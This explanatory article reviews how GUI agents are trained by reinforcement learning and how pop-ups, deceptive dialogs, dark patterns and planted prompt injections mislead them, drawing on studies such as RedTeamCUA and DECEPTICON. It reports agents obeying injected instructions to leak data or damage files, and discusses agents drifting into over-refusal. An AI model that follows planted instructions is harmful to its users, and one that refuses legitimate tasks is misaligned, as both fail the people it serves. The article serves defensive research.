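# Adversarial pop-ups and injected content in the reinforcement learning of GUI agents

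## How GUI agents are trained and how interface content misleads them

A GUI agent is an AI model that operates software through its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and text fields that a person sees. A user describes a task, such as booking a hotel or tidying a spreadsheet, and the agent carries it out on a browser, phone or desktop by reading the screen and issuing clicks, taps and typed text. It needs no special connection to each program, so in principle it can operate anything a person can. Because it reads the screen, it also takes in whatever advertisers, strangers and criminals have put there. Many developers now train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on scored tasks. It is not obvious whether that training makes an agent more or less likely to click a fake button or obey a planted instruction, or what changes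 when developers deliberately include such content in training.

Every GUI agent runs in a loop. A program captures the current screen and sends it to the model with the task and a record of recent steps. The model returns an action, such as clicking a certain point or typing a line of text. The program carries out the action, captures the new screen and repeats the process until the model signals that the task is finished or the step limit is reached. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation calls this the "agent loop", and OpenAI's *Computer use* guide describes the same cycle.

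The model may receive a screenshot, an accessibility tree, or both. An accessibility tree is a text list of a page's elements and their labels, which browsers and operating systems produce for screen-reading software. An agent that has only the screenshot gives coordinates for each click, while an agent with the tree can pick an element by its number. The tree also gives attackers a place to hide text, because a label may contain words that never appear on the visible page.

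### Training by trial and reward

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate recorded examples of good behaviour. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, that a single wrong click can take an agent trained by imitation to a screen that isn't in its examples, and errors then accumulate. In online reinforcement learning (online RL), the model acts in a live environment and its developers update it on the rewards its attempts earn, which lets it practise recovering from its own mistakes. OpenAI used reinforcement learning for the model behind its Operator product, which the company presented in *Computer-Using Agent* in January 2025.

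*UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) describes a recent version of the procedure for a desktop agent. Each training task pairs a written instruction with a computer in a known starting state and a verifier, a small program that checks whether the task was completed. The current version of the model attempts the task in several independent copies of that computer, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. The verifier inspects the final state of each copy and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The learning algorithm then makes the actions in successful rollouts more likely and those in failed rollouts less likely, and the cycle repeats with other tasks.

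When no program can check the result, another model can judge it. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) ran a phone agent four times on each task, for at most 50 steps per run, and had a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) judge success from up to ten screenshots.

A common algorithm for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics problems in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO scores each rollout against the other rollouts of the same task. The resulting number, the advantage, is the rollout's reward minus the mean reward of the group, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

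$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. Suppose one rollout out of four succeeds. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If two of the four succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1, so a rare success gets a larger advantage than a common one. If all four succeed, or all four fail, the rewards are identical and the group provides no training signal, so the Tencent team drops such groups.

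The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO limits how much changing these probabilities can improve the objective in a single update, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. In the basic form of the algorithm, the same advantage applies to everything the model produced during the rollout, so if a rollout has forty clicks, the useful and pointless ones all get the same advantage.

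Developers often adjust the standard method. The Tencent team subtracts a mean reward weighted by rollout length but does not divide by the standard deviation, because division can exaggerate small differences when nearly all rollouts end the same way. With seven successes out of eight, the standard formula gives the one failure an advantage of about −2.65. Subtraction alone gives −0.875 if the rollouts are equally long. The team can also have a teacher model mark the steps that mattered and shift the credit or blame towards those steps.

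### Interruptions, deceptive elements and injections

People often use "pop-up attack" or "adversarial environment" for several things that call for quite different behaviour from the agent.

An interruption is an unexpected pop-up or alert that gets in the agent's way but serves no attacker's goal, such as a low-battery warning that covers the "Send" button while the agent is writing a message. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, count unexpected windows, system alerts and sudden jumps between apps as interruptions. The agent has to deal with the interruption and carry on, which often means clicking on it.

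A deceptive element is a dialog, button or form made to look legitimate so that the agent acts against its user's interest. For example, while an agent compares hotel prices, a notice in the site's own colours might say that the session has expired and show a sign-in button that leads to a password-stealing page. The notice need not contain anything that looks like a command to an AI. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with ordinary-looking notices like this one, in which the harmful destination appears only in the page's code. To correctly ignore the button, the agent must recognise that something is wrong, or at least that its task doesn't require a login.

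An injection is a set of instructions that a third party plants in content the agent reads. For example, suppose a user asks for a summary of a kettle's reviews, and one review contains a sentence telling AI assistants to send the user's order history to a stranger. The agent should keep reading the review, since the task requires it, but should treat the sentence as part of its content and not as an instruction to follow.

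Real attacks can combine these types. For example, a fake dialog may also contain a written command. The distinction still matters for training because an agent that learns to close battery warnings does not thereby learn to spot a fake login page, and neither skill is closely related to ignoring a command in a product review.

### The 2024 pop-up study

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) ran an early test of how easily such content misleads agents in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*. They tested five general-purpose models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) without further training. The agents attempted 50 easy tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that runs on a real Ubuntu desktop inside a virtual machine, and 72 easy tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. Some agents saw only screenshots, while others saw screenshots with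 numbered tags on the clickable items, along with the accessibility tree.

The researchers drew a pop-up on the agent's view of the screen whenever there was room for it. By default, the pop-up contained a phrase that echoed the user's task, an instruction to click and a fake confirmation button, so it combined a deceptive element with an injection. If the agent clicked it, the test harness discarded the click and the agent wasted a step.

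Across all settings, agents clicked the pop-up on 86% of the steps where one was present.

| Setting | Steps with a click on the pop-up | Task success without pop-ups | Task success with pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, screenshot only | 93% | 15% | 3% |
| OSWorld, tags and accessibility tree | 92% | 36% | 6% |
| VisualWebArena, tags and accessibility tree | 73% | 53% | 46% |

The 47% drop in task success reported in the paper is relative; average success fell from about 35% to about 18%. Most of the drop was on OSWorld, where tasks take many steps and an agent that keeps clicking a dead button reaches the 15-step limit. More than half of the VisualWebArena tasks need five steps or fewer, so an agent could waste most of its clicks there and still finish. The paper also notes that task success understates the harm, since a real click might have opened a malicious site or started a download.

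A control with blank pop-ups helps to separate the effects of distraction and deception. The tagged OSWorld agent on GPT-4 Turbo clicked blank pop-ups on only 3.7% of steps, compared with 91.8% for the full version. Task success still fell from 52% to 38% with blank pop-ups, and it fell to 8% with full ones. The text therefore accounted for most of the clicks and most of the drop in task success.

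Warnings did not stop agents from clicking pop-ups. An instruction to ignore pop-ups, added to the system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before its task), changed click rates by at most about three percentage points. A more specific warning, which also covered on-screen instructions to click, cut the rate for the screenshot-only agent from 93% to 52% but barely changed it on VisualWebArena.

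The 2025 conference version of the study also includes results for a warning repeated at every step. The warning reduced the screenshot-only agent's pop-up clicks to 5.9% of steps, but the agent still clicked a pop-up at least once in 32% of the tasks. Task success rose only from 2% to 8%, compared with 18% for the same agent without pop-ups or warnings. The authors suspect that the emphasis on safety made the agent worse at planning and at locating things on the screen.

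Later models and tests have superseded these rates, and the study could not show how GUI training affects an agent because it deliberately excluded models that others had fine-tuned for GUI use. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with pop-ups that a model writes to fit the task in progress, with one option to trust the message and another to reject it. Across 50 such tasks, attacks succeeded 94% of the time against Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 44% against Claude 4.5 Opus, and 92% to 100% against six open models built for computer use. Newer models have since replaced both Claude versions. The problem clearly persisted after the 2024 models, but comparing the earlier 86% with this 94% would mean little because the attacks and counting methods differ.

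### Three measures of susceptibility

The attack success rate is the share of attacked attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal. Success under attack is the share of attacked attempts in which the agent still completes the user's task. The clean-to-attacked gap is the task success rate without attacks minus success under attack, in percentage points.

The attack success rate depends on how a study counts and defines success, which a headline figure doesn't show. Zhang, Yu and Yang counted steps in their main results, whereas the definition here counts whole attempts. Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted the attack as successful if it worked in any of the three runs. If the runs of a task are independent, a 94% rate counted this way could mean that the attack worked in as few as 61% of single runs. Some researchers count a click as success, while others require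 the agent to hand over a password or download the file.

Interruptions have no attacker, and so no attack success rate, so researchers have to rely on task success and the gap between undisturbed and interrupted runs. In tests by Gan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 74.2% of tasks on an undisturbed phone and 64.8% with external interruptions, a gap of 9.4 points. Human testers completed 94.1% in both conditions.

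The three measures can move in different directions. In an invented example, an agent attempts 100 tasks on clean pages and the same 100 with a deceptive dialog added to each. Its developers then train two new versions, one for skill at ordinary tasks and one for caution around dialogs.

| Invented agent | Success without attacks | Success under attack | Clean-to-attacked gap | Attack success rate |
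|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 30% |
| After training for skill | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 40% |
| After training for caution | 40% | 35% | 5 points | 5% |

Training for skill raised success under attack by 20 points, but the attacker also succeeded in 40 attempts instead of 30, and the gap doubled. A developer who looked only at success under attack would wrongly conclude that the agent had become more robust. After training for caution, the attacker almost always failed and the gap halved, but the agent completed fewer tasks than before, with or without an attack. The gap shrank partly because the agent succeeded less often without an attack.

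Subtracting the task success rate under attack from 100% doesn't give the attack success rate either. An agent might book the right hotel but type the user's password into a false login page along the way. Such an attempt is a compromised completion, and it counts as a success for both the user and the attacker. In the row for skill, the 60 completed tasks and the 40 successful attacks could be entirely separate attempts, or all 40 attacks could have happened in attempts that would pass a check of the user's task.

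## What the reward teaches an agent about a pop-up

A compromised completion, such as the hotel booking that gave away a password, only hides a problem when it happens in a test. In training it can make the problem worse, because rewarding a successful rollout makes its actions more likely, including typing the password. How developers score attempts therefore matters a lot when they put deceptive dialogs into a training environment.

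Besides a compromised completion, an attacked attempt can end in three ways. In a safe completion, the agent finishes the user's task and the attacker gains nothing. In a safe failure, the agent doesn't finish the task, but the attacker still gains nothing. In a compromised failure, the agent doesn't finish the task and also helps the attacker.

A reward for completing the task gives an agent enough incentive to close an ordinary interruption, such as a battery warning, that is in its way. For deceptive elements and injections, the reward must also account for harm.

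### Four ways to score an attempt

The simplest is the ordinary task-only reward of 1 or 0, which ignores whatever else happened along the way.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced ARLAS, a method that gives a web agent made-up private data, such as an address and a password, and trains it alongside an attacker model that tries to make it reveal the data. The agent earns +1 if it completes the task without leaking anything and −1 if it leaks, fails or runs out of steps. *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward values in a method called DMAST, whose agent also sees screenshots. In both methods a leak ends the attempt immediately, so the agent gets −1 even if it would have gone on to finish the task.

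*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent that works through function calls rather than a screen, but a GUI agent could use the same reward. The agent earns 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for failing safely and −1 for any compromise, even if it also completed the task. The agent continues after a successful attack, and separate checks then record whether the attack worked and whether the agent completed the task.

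In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a web agent on simulated pages, with a language model as judge. The agent earns +1 if the judge decides that it completed the user's task. A failure earns −1, unless the attacker declared a target, meaning a specific action it wanted the agent to take, and the agent avoided that action. In that case the failure earns 0.

| Outcome | Task only | ARLAS and DMAST | CoER | AdvSim2Real |
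|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Compromised completion | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 if the judge accepts it |
| Safe failure | 0 | −1 | −0.2 | 0 (−1 without a declared target) |
| Compromised failure | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The AdvSim2Real reward formula ignores the attacker's target whenever the judge passes the attempt, so an agent that follows the attacker and still completes the task can earn full reward. Often it doesn't, because the attacker in that study mainly tries to stop the task, and following the attacker usually makes the task fail. In one of the paper's examples, an injected notice gets the untrained agent to press a forbidden reset button, and the judge fails the attempt. The reward can miss harms that leave the task intact, such as a stolen password.

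### Eight rollouts under each reward

Suppose an agent attempts one attacked task eight times, with three safe completions, two compromised completions, two compromised failures and one safe failure. Under the task-only reward, the five completions earn 1 and the three failures earn 0. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each completion gets an advantage of (1 − 0.625) / 0.48, or about +0.77. The same formula gives the other columns below.

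| Outcome (number of rollouts) | Task only | ARLAS and DMAST | CoER | AdvSim2Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion (3) | +0.77 | +1.29 | +1.24 | +0.73 |
| Compromised completion (2) | +0.77 | −0.77 | −0.92 | +0.73 |
| Safe failure (1) | −1.29 | −0.77 | −0.05 | −0.44 |
| Compromised failure (2) | −1.29 | −0.77 | −0.92 | −1.60 |

The table simplifies the methods. CoER does not normalise within groups, AdvSim2Real gives extra weight to tasks the agent solves about half the time, and DMAST slightly reduces the reward for long successful attempts. The AdvSim2Real column also assumes that the attacker declared a target and that the judge accepts both compromised completions. If the judge rejects them, every compromised rollout gets −0.94 and the safe failure gets +0.13, so the update would make that failure slightly more likely.

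With the task-only reward, a compromised rollout that completes the task gets the same positive advantage as a safe one that does, which also reinforces the click on the fake button. The two compromised rollouts that failed discourage that click. The advantages of the four compromised rollouts add up to −1.03, so on balance this group makes falling for the trap less likely, because only half of them completed the task, compared with three out of four safe ones. If the trap didn't interfere with the task, compromised rollouts would succeed as often as safe ones, and training would on balance neither encourage nor discourage the click. If clicking the fake button also closed the dialog, the agent might complete the task more often by clicking it, and training would reinforce the click.

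The same four rollouts add up to −3.10 under the ARLAS and DMAST reward and −3.67 under CoER's. Under both rewards, every compromised rollout counts against the behaviour, whether or not the trap interfered with the task.

Compromised completions are common. Zhang and colleagues attacked Qwen3.5-9B, before training it with CoER, on 1,187 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. The model completed the user's task in 61.1% of attempts, but did so safely in only 39.6%. The other 21.5% of attempts were compromised completions, which a task-only reward would have scored as successes. On tasks that took the model at least eight function calls without an attack, it completed 47.5% under attack but only 22.3% safely, so more than half of the completions were compromised.

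The two rewards that always penalise a compromise also differ from each other. Let $S$ be the share of safe completions and $A$ the attack success rate, both as fractions of all attempts. The average reward is then

$$\bar{R}_{\text{ARLAS, DMAST}} = 2S - 1, \qquad \bar{R}_{\text{CoER}} = 1.2\,S - 0.8\,A - 0.2.$$

The ARLAS and DMAST formula does not include the attack success rate. An agent trained on that reward has a reason to avoid leaks only because a leak stops a rollout from counting as a safe completion. If the agent can't complete the task anyway, every rollout gets −1, whether or not there is a leak, and the agent learns nothing about the attack. CoER's reward would still distinguish leaks from harmless failures. With four of each in a group of eight, the same normalisation gives the harmless failures +1 and the leaks −1.

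### When a group carries no signal

Under GRPO, an agent learns nothing from a group of rollouts with identical rewards, and this is a particular problem with traps. If all eight rollouts fall for a fake form under the ARLAS reward, all eight earn −1, and the group contains no better response to learn from. If none falls for it and all complete the task, all eight earn +1. If none falls for it but some fail for other reasons, the agent still learns something about the task, but not about the form.

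Early in training, groups in which every rollout fails can be common. If each rollout independently has a 5% chance of ending in a safe completion, a group of eight contains no safe completion 66% of the time. With 16 rollouts per group, the number used for both ARLAS and DMAST, this happens 44% of the time. So the traps that most often fool the agent, which it has most to learn from, are also the most likely to give it no training signal. The problem also occurs without attacks. In the first agent update of one recorded AdvSim2Real run, on clean tasks with six rollouts each, 178 of 300 groups had uniform rewards.

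Developers first train the agent on imitation data, partly so that it will resist a trap in some attempts and not in others. During reinforcement learning, it can then learn from the contrast within a group of attempts. Wang and colleagues found that their base models usually had low success rates as both agents and attackers, which made exploration inefficient. They had larger models play both roles for 10,000 episodes, kept the episodes in which either side reached its goal, and trained the smaller models to imitate the successful side. Liu and colleagues did much the same, and added successful attempts on clean pages so that the agent would not become overly defensive.

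Selecting tasks also helps. For the RL stage, Liu and colleagues kept only tasks on which the agent succeeded more than 20% of the time without an attack and the attacker succeeded more than 10% of the time. The agent therefore gets no RL practice on tasks it finds very hard, though the formula above suggests this reward would have taught it little on them anyway.

CoER avoids the comparison within a group by using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older RL algorithm, with a critic. The critic is a second model that estimates the reward to expect from the attempt so far. The advantage depends on how the outcome compares with that estimate, so even a single rollout can provide a signal, and Zhang and colleagues run each training configuration only once at a time. But if every attempt at a task ends in −1, the critic will come to predict −1 and the signal will fade.

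### Why a safe failure has to cost something

If developers rewarded safety alone, an agent that declined every task would get a perfect score, because it would never click a fake button. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) trains an agent against generated adversarial tasks. It adds a usefulness reward to a safety reward of +1 or −1, because the agent might otherwise reject a whole task when it should ignore only the harmful part. Liu and colleagues give the same reason for penalising safe failures in DMAST.

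Another solution is to multiply the task score by a safety score, as Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) do for a desktop agent in *Beyond Task Completion*. The safety score drops to 0 if the agent triggers a hazard such as a deceptive pop-up. For tasks that are either done or not done, a safe completion earns 1 and everything else earns 0. After GRPO's normalisation, this reward is equivalent to that of ARLAS and DMAST, because adding a constant to all rewards or multiplying them by a positive number does not change the advantages. However, Kang and colleagues put their hazards into the imitation data and ran online RL only on ordinary tasks, so their results are not a test of this reward in RL.

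How much to penalize a safe failure is a harder question. An agent that refuses everything averages −1 under ARLAS, the lowest possible reward, and −0.2 under CoER. By CoER's formula, trying a task beats refusing it only if $S$ is more than two thirds of $A$. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B meets this condition on the whole test set, with an average reward of about −0.06. On the long tasks, its 22.3% safe completion and 55.6% attack success give an average of about −0.38, so an agent at that level would do better by refusing all of them. These are test tasks, and training should raise $S$ and lower $A$, but they show where CoER's reward can favor refusing. The ARLAS reward removes that incentive but treats a leaked password as no worse than a safe failure. I expect neither choice to be right for every deployment, since a leaked password harms some users far more than an unfinished task.

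In some attempts, the agent should stop. Kang and colleagues want an agent to refuse when the user's goal is harmful or when there is no safe way to reach it, and they teach refusal of harmful goals through separate demonstrations. The hazards they add to ordinary tasks always leave a safe way to finish. Hashmi and colleagues did not verify that a task remained feasible after an injection, so their reward may sometimes punish an agent for failing a task that the attack had made impossible.

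Some evidence suggests that agents retreat into inaction, but it is thin. Liu and colleagues gave an untrained agent a security-focused prompt and tested it on 100 tasks from VisualWebArena. Attack success fell from 41.2% to 8.2% and task success from 6.2% to 3.1%, a result they call "refusal collapse". The drop in task success is only about three tasks, and on the simpler MiniWob++ web tasks, task success was about the same with the prompt (15.3%) as without it (14.0%). Zhang and colleagues tested several models that other researchers had trained for safety. Adaptive attacks succeeded against one of them only 2.4% of the time, but it completed just 7.6% of tasks when it was not under attack. They caution that such totals do not show whether refusal was the cause.

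### What automatic checks miss

All of these rewards depend on the training program detecting whether the agent was compromised. ARLAS and DMAST search the agent's actions for the made-up private data. String matching takes little compute and its matches are hard to dispute, but it finds only leaks, and only when the data appears in a form it is programmed to match. It misses an agent that clicks a malicious link or changes a setting for the attacker without leaking data. The underlying tasks also never require the private data, so typing it is always wrong during training. An agent could therefore score well by learning never to enter a password, without learning to tell a real login page from a fake one.

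CoER's programs check function calls or the final state against a specified attack goal, which covers more kinds of harm. An agent that carries out part of an attack can still pass these checks. When Zhang and colleagues later selected demonstrations for imitation, they required that the attack fail and the task be completed, and they also removed runs in which the agent had performed the main malicious action.

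A language model can judge outcomes that no one has written a program to check, but it makes mistakes of its own. The AdvSim2Real judge accepted two attempts that submitted totals of 10,102 and 8,862 when the right answer was 21,042. On another task it passed all six rollouts despite wrong totals, which also left the group without a training signal. When Hashmi and colleagues ran agents on clean pages in a real browser, the judge accepted 7.5% to 10.4% of the attempts that failed a strict check of the submitted form.

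The judge also reads the same untrusted pages as the agent, including any text planted to mislead the agent. The agent's closing message can affect the verdict too. In 13.4% of the pairs where the judge passed the run without an attack and failed the run with one, the agent took the same actions both times and only its closing message differed. In some of these pairs, the simulated site showed a notice after the agent's click saying that the submission was blocked, and the agent reported this.

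Checks of the final state can miss a different kind of harm. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) added safety conditions to the usual success checks for desktop tasks. An agent without safeguards completed 62.2% of the tasks safely and broke a safety condition while completing the other 37.8%. The original checks would have counted both as successes. But a condition on the final state can only catch harm that is still visible at the end. It can miss an agent that opens a phishing page and closes it again, or one that sends a file to a stranger and leaves the original where it was.

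Kang and colleagues check for hazards after every step and label the whole attempt unsafe once the agent triggers one, even if it later undoes the damage. They can do this because they planted each hazard and wrote a detector for it. Hu and colleagues argue more generally that a success check at the end rarely captures everything a user wants, and call for rewards that also depend on how the agent reached the result and whether it can recover from its mistakes.

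## Why ordinary task training could raise or lower susceptibility

Developers often train GUI agents by rewarding them for completing ordinary tasks, without adding fake forms or planted instructions. This training never penalises an agent for helping an attacker, because there is no attacker. It can still change how the agent responds to a later attack, and there are plausible arguments for both higher and lower susceptibility.

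For an attack to work, the agent has to reach the attacker's content, try to do what the attacker wants, and manage to do it:

$$\text{attack success rate} = P(\text{reach}) \times P(\text{try} \mid \text{reach}) \times P(\text{complete} \mid \text{try})$$

*Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (2026) applies a shorter version of this formula to agents that do not use a GUI. It separates how often an agent encounters an injection from how often the attack then succeeds. The attack never succeeded in 579 attempts where the agent did not encounter the injection.

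Task training is meant to improve the first and last factors. An agent that navigates websites more reliably will also reach more of the pages where attackers have planted content, and an agent that can upload files for its user can also upload them for an attacker. If the middle factor stayed the same, ordinary training would raise the attack success rate. Training's effect on that factor is harder to determine.

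### Attempted and completed attacks

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones et al., 2025) measured attempted attacks and successful ones separately. In each of its 864 tests, a user asks for something harmless, such as help installing a program, and the agent consults a forum post, shared file or chat message where an attacker has planted instructions to damage the user's computer or steal files from it. The researchers usually started the agent on the page with the injection, so that poor navigation would not look like resistance. A program checked whether the attack had worked, and GPT-4o judged from the record whether the agent had attempted it. Each test ran three times, and an attack counted as successful if it worked in any run.

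An agent based on GPT-4o attempted the attack in 92.5% of tests and completed it in 66.2%. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted it in 64.4% and completed it in 42.9%. The gap between attempts and completions was especially wide for file theft, because the agent has to find the file, copy its contents and send them somewhere, whereas deleting a file can take a single command. On the forum, the GPT-4o agent attempted 88% of the thefts and completed none.

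An agent that tries to follow planted instructions can therefore still have a low attack success rate if it isn't skilled enough to carry them out. If the GPT-4o agent had become better at using a computer but no more cautious, its attack success rate could have risen towards 92.5%.

Liao and colleagues also ran newer agents on 50 of the tests with the highest attack success rates, this time requiring the agents to find the page themselves. They classified by hand how each attempt ended, and the three factors come from the counts of each outcome.

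| Agent | Reached the injection | Tried the attack once there | Completed the attack once tried | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% | 91% | 78% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 78% | 77% | 80% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 89% | 97% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.5, the attack success rate rose by 33 points, although the two agents tried the attack about equally often once they had reached it. The rise came from better navigation and better execution. Opus 4.6 reached every injection and completed every attack it tried, but it recognised the injection in 25 of the 50 tests and carried on with the user's task. (The table omits Sonnet 4.5, at 60%, because ten of its attempts ended abruptly.)

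These are different models with different training data and safety training, so the table can't show how reinforcement learning affected any of them. It does show that skill alone can make attacks succeed more often, and that a more skilled model can be more cautious.

Attack success can also depend more on the situation than on the model. *MIRAGE* (2026) planted injections in user-generated content in phone apps, and they succeeded against five agents at similar rates, from 23.0% to 30.2%. The rates varied more with the app and the attacker's aim. Attacks that needed the agent to type something often failed because the screen had no text field.

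### Practice with harmless pop-ups

Habit is one reason to expect more attempts after clean training. On ordinary websites, pressing the most prominent button is often the quickest way past a cookie notice and has no bad consequences for the agent, so training will reinforce many such clicks. The agent could learn to accept any dialog that appears, including a fake one.

The same practice could also make agents safer. They might learn to treat dialogs as obstacles, get better at finding the small icon that closes them, and return to the task. They could also learn to back out of a wrong page, although that doesn't help if they have already typed a password into it. Either lesson would improve performance on harmless pop-ups, so we can't tell from a rising success rate in training which one the agent learned.

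*RiskWebWorld* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has this difficulty. It trained agents on live websites, using tasks from fraud and compliance work at the Chinese company Ant Group, such as looking up a merchant's registration or a ship's last port. The agents run into CAPTCHAs, cookie notices, requests to choose a region and slow pages, none of which were added for the experiment.

The team trained two open models with GRPO on 640 tasks outside the test set, with four rollouts per group and at most 20 steps per rollout. A language model scored each rollout 1.0 for a correct answer, 0.3 for a reasonable attempt or 0.1 for merely finishing within the step limit. The agent also gained 0.02 for each correctly formatted action and lost 0.02 for each malformed one.

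Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate on the 1,513 test tasks rose from 20.2% before training to 36.4% after, and Kimi-VL-A3B's rose from 12.2% to 20.0%. Because each model is compared with itself, the gains are good evidence that the training improved task performance. The gains persisted with a shorter system prompt that the agents had not seen in training.

But Chen and colleagues measured only task success. An agent that accepted every cookie notice and one that rejected them all would score the same if they found the same answers. The results also combine tasks with and without pop-ups, so they don't show that the agents got better at handling interruptions, let alone deceptive elements.

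A reward for speed could strengthen the habit of accepting, since finding the "reject" option often takes extra steps. The RiskWebWorld reward shrinks slightly as rollouts get longer, but probably not enough to matter. If the shortest rollout in a group takes ten steps, an eleventh step lowers a correct rollout's reward by about 0.005, which is less than the 0.02 it receives for correct formatting.

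### Following instructions and keeping to the goal

Much of the text on a screen consists of genuine instructions, such as to enter a code or tick a box before continuing. Training rewards an agent for following these instructions when they help with the task. As the agent gets better at this, it may also become more likely to follow planted instructions, especially ones that look like a step in the user's task. But the reward depends on the result the user asked for, so training could also teach the agent to ignore anything that doesn't lead to that result.

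*LaSM* (Yan, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to support the first argument. The paper is mainly about a defence that amplifies certain layers of a model without retraining it, but it compares this defence with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. DPO is normally done offline on a fixed set of pairs, unlike online RL.

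The researchers added pop-ups in 12 styles to 200 screenshots and asked each model which button to press. The defence rate is the share of screenshots on which the model chose to close the pop-up. In half the styles, the pop-up's text was related to the user's request, for instance by offering something the user was looking for.

| Model | Pop-up text | Defence rate, untuned | Defence rate after DPO |
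|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Unrelated to the task | 18.9% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Related to the task | 14.8% | 10.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | Unrelated to the task | 68.6% | 52.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | Related to the task | 60.8% | 44.9% |

The supplement to *LaSM* highlights the 15.9% and describes DPO as a method for improving task alignment. It argues that the tuned model mistakes a related pop-up for part of the task, and that better task-following alone "may backfire". The 15.9% looks much less dramatic beside the untuned model's 18.9%, and it comes from pop-ups unrelated to the task. The decline on LLaVA is larger. (The main text gives different DPO averages, including 1.42% for LLaVA, which do not match the paper's own table.)

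The comparison is evidence that this tuning made the models worse at this test, but there is less evidence for the explanation that the tuned models were confusing pop-ups with the task. If they were, the drop should be much larger on related pop-ups. For Qwen2-VL, it was 4.3 points on related pop-ups and 3.0 on unrelated ones, and for LLaVA it was about 16 points on both. Elsewhere, Yan and colleagues describe the same DPO baseline as penalising unsafe behaviour. If that description is correct, the result would show a failed attempt at safety training and would be little evidence about training for ordinary tasks.

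The defence rate is also a crude measure of deception. It counts every action other than closing the pop-up as a failure, even a click on the page behind it. It depends heavily on the prompt too. Under the standard prompt, the model had only to identify the button that would accomplish the user's request. With an added instruction to close the page if nothing was useful, untuned Qwen2-VL closed 96.3% of unrelated pop-ups and 92.7% of related ones. The model could evidently find the close button but did not select it by default.

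Another comparison in the paper slightly supports the idea that GUI training helps. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B is a version of Qwen2-VL-7B that other developers trained for GUI work. On a separate set of pop-up screenshots, it closed 13.3% of the pop-ups, compared with 8.1% for Qwen2-VL-7B. The difference might reflect better grounding, the ability to locate the right item on a screen. But OS-Atlas used its own prompt, so training may not account for the whole difference, and the model still failed on most screenshots.

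RedTeamCUA gives some indirect support to the idea that agents are less susceptible when they keep more firmly to the user's goal. Attacks succeeded less often when the user's instructions were more specific, perhaps because the agent then relied less on the page to work out what to do. However, this was a change to the prompt, not to the model's training. Keeping to the goal also offers limited protection against the attacks in that study, because the planted text presents the harmful step as necessary for the user's task. An agent that accepts this will carry out the step in order to finish the task.

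### Stronger models and manipulative designs

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found that stronger agents fall for dark patterns more often, which suggests that general skill isn't enough to see through manipulation. Dark patterns are interface designs that steer users into choices they didn't intend. Examples include a pre-selected charge for faster shipping and a false warning that an item is about to sell out. The researchers generated 600 web tasks with dark patterns, along with control versions that had none.

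Six agents based on leading models of the time completed at least 98.7% of the control tasks. When dark patterns were present, the agents fell for them in 60% to 79% of attempts, compared with 31% for human participants. The researchers then varied model size in one family and the amount of reasoning in another model.

| Model | Setting | Fell for the dark pattern | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
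| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion parameters | 38.5% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72 billion parameters | 73.7% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to 256 reasoning tokens | 37.6% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to 16,384 reasoning tokens | 71.2% | 26.9% |

OpenAI's o3 showed no such rise when it reasoned for longer, but no improvement either.

Some of the increase with size probably reflects competence, as in RedTeamCUA. A compromised completion counts towards both rates in the table. For the smallest Qwen model, the two rates add up to only 50.2%, so at least about half of its attempts neither completed the task nor fell for a dark pattern. For the largest, they add up to 112.3%, so at least 12% of its attempts did both. The small model may have avoided many dark patterns because it got stuck.

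That explanation is incomplete, at least for reasoning, because an agent can correctly close a pop-up and still be influenced by what it read there. In one task, a pop-up urged the agent to buy a particular air fryer before it sold out. With the small reasoning budget, Gemini closed the pop-up, dismissed it as marketing and chose a different air fryer. With the large budget, it also closed the pop-up, but later treated the promotion as a possible sign of quality and chose the advertised air fryer.

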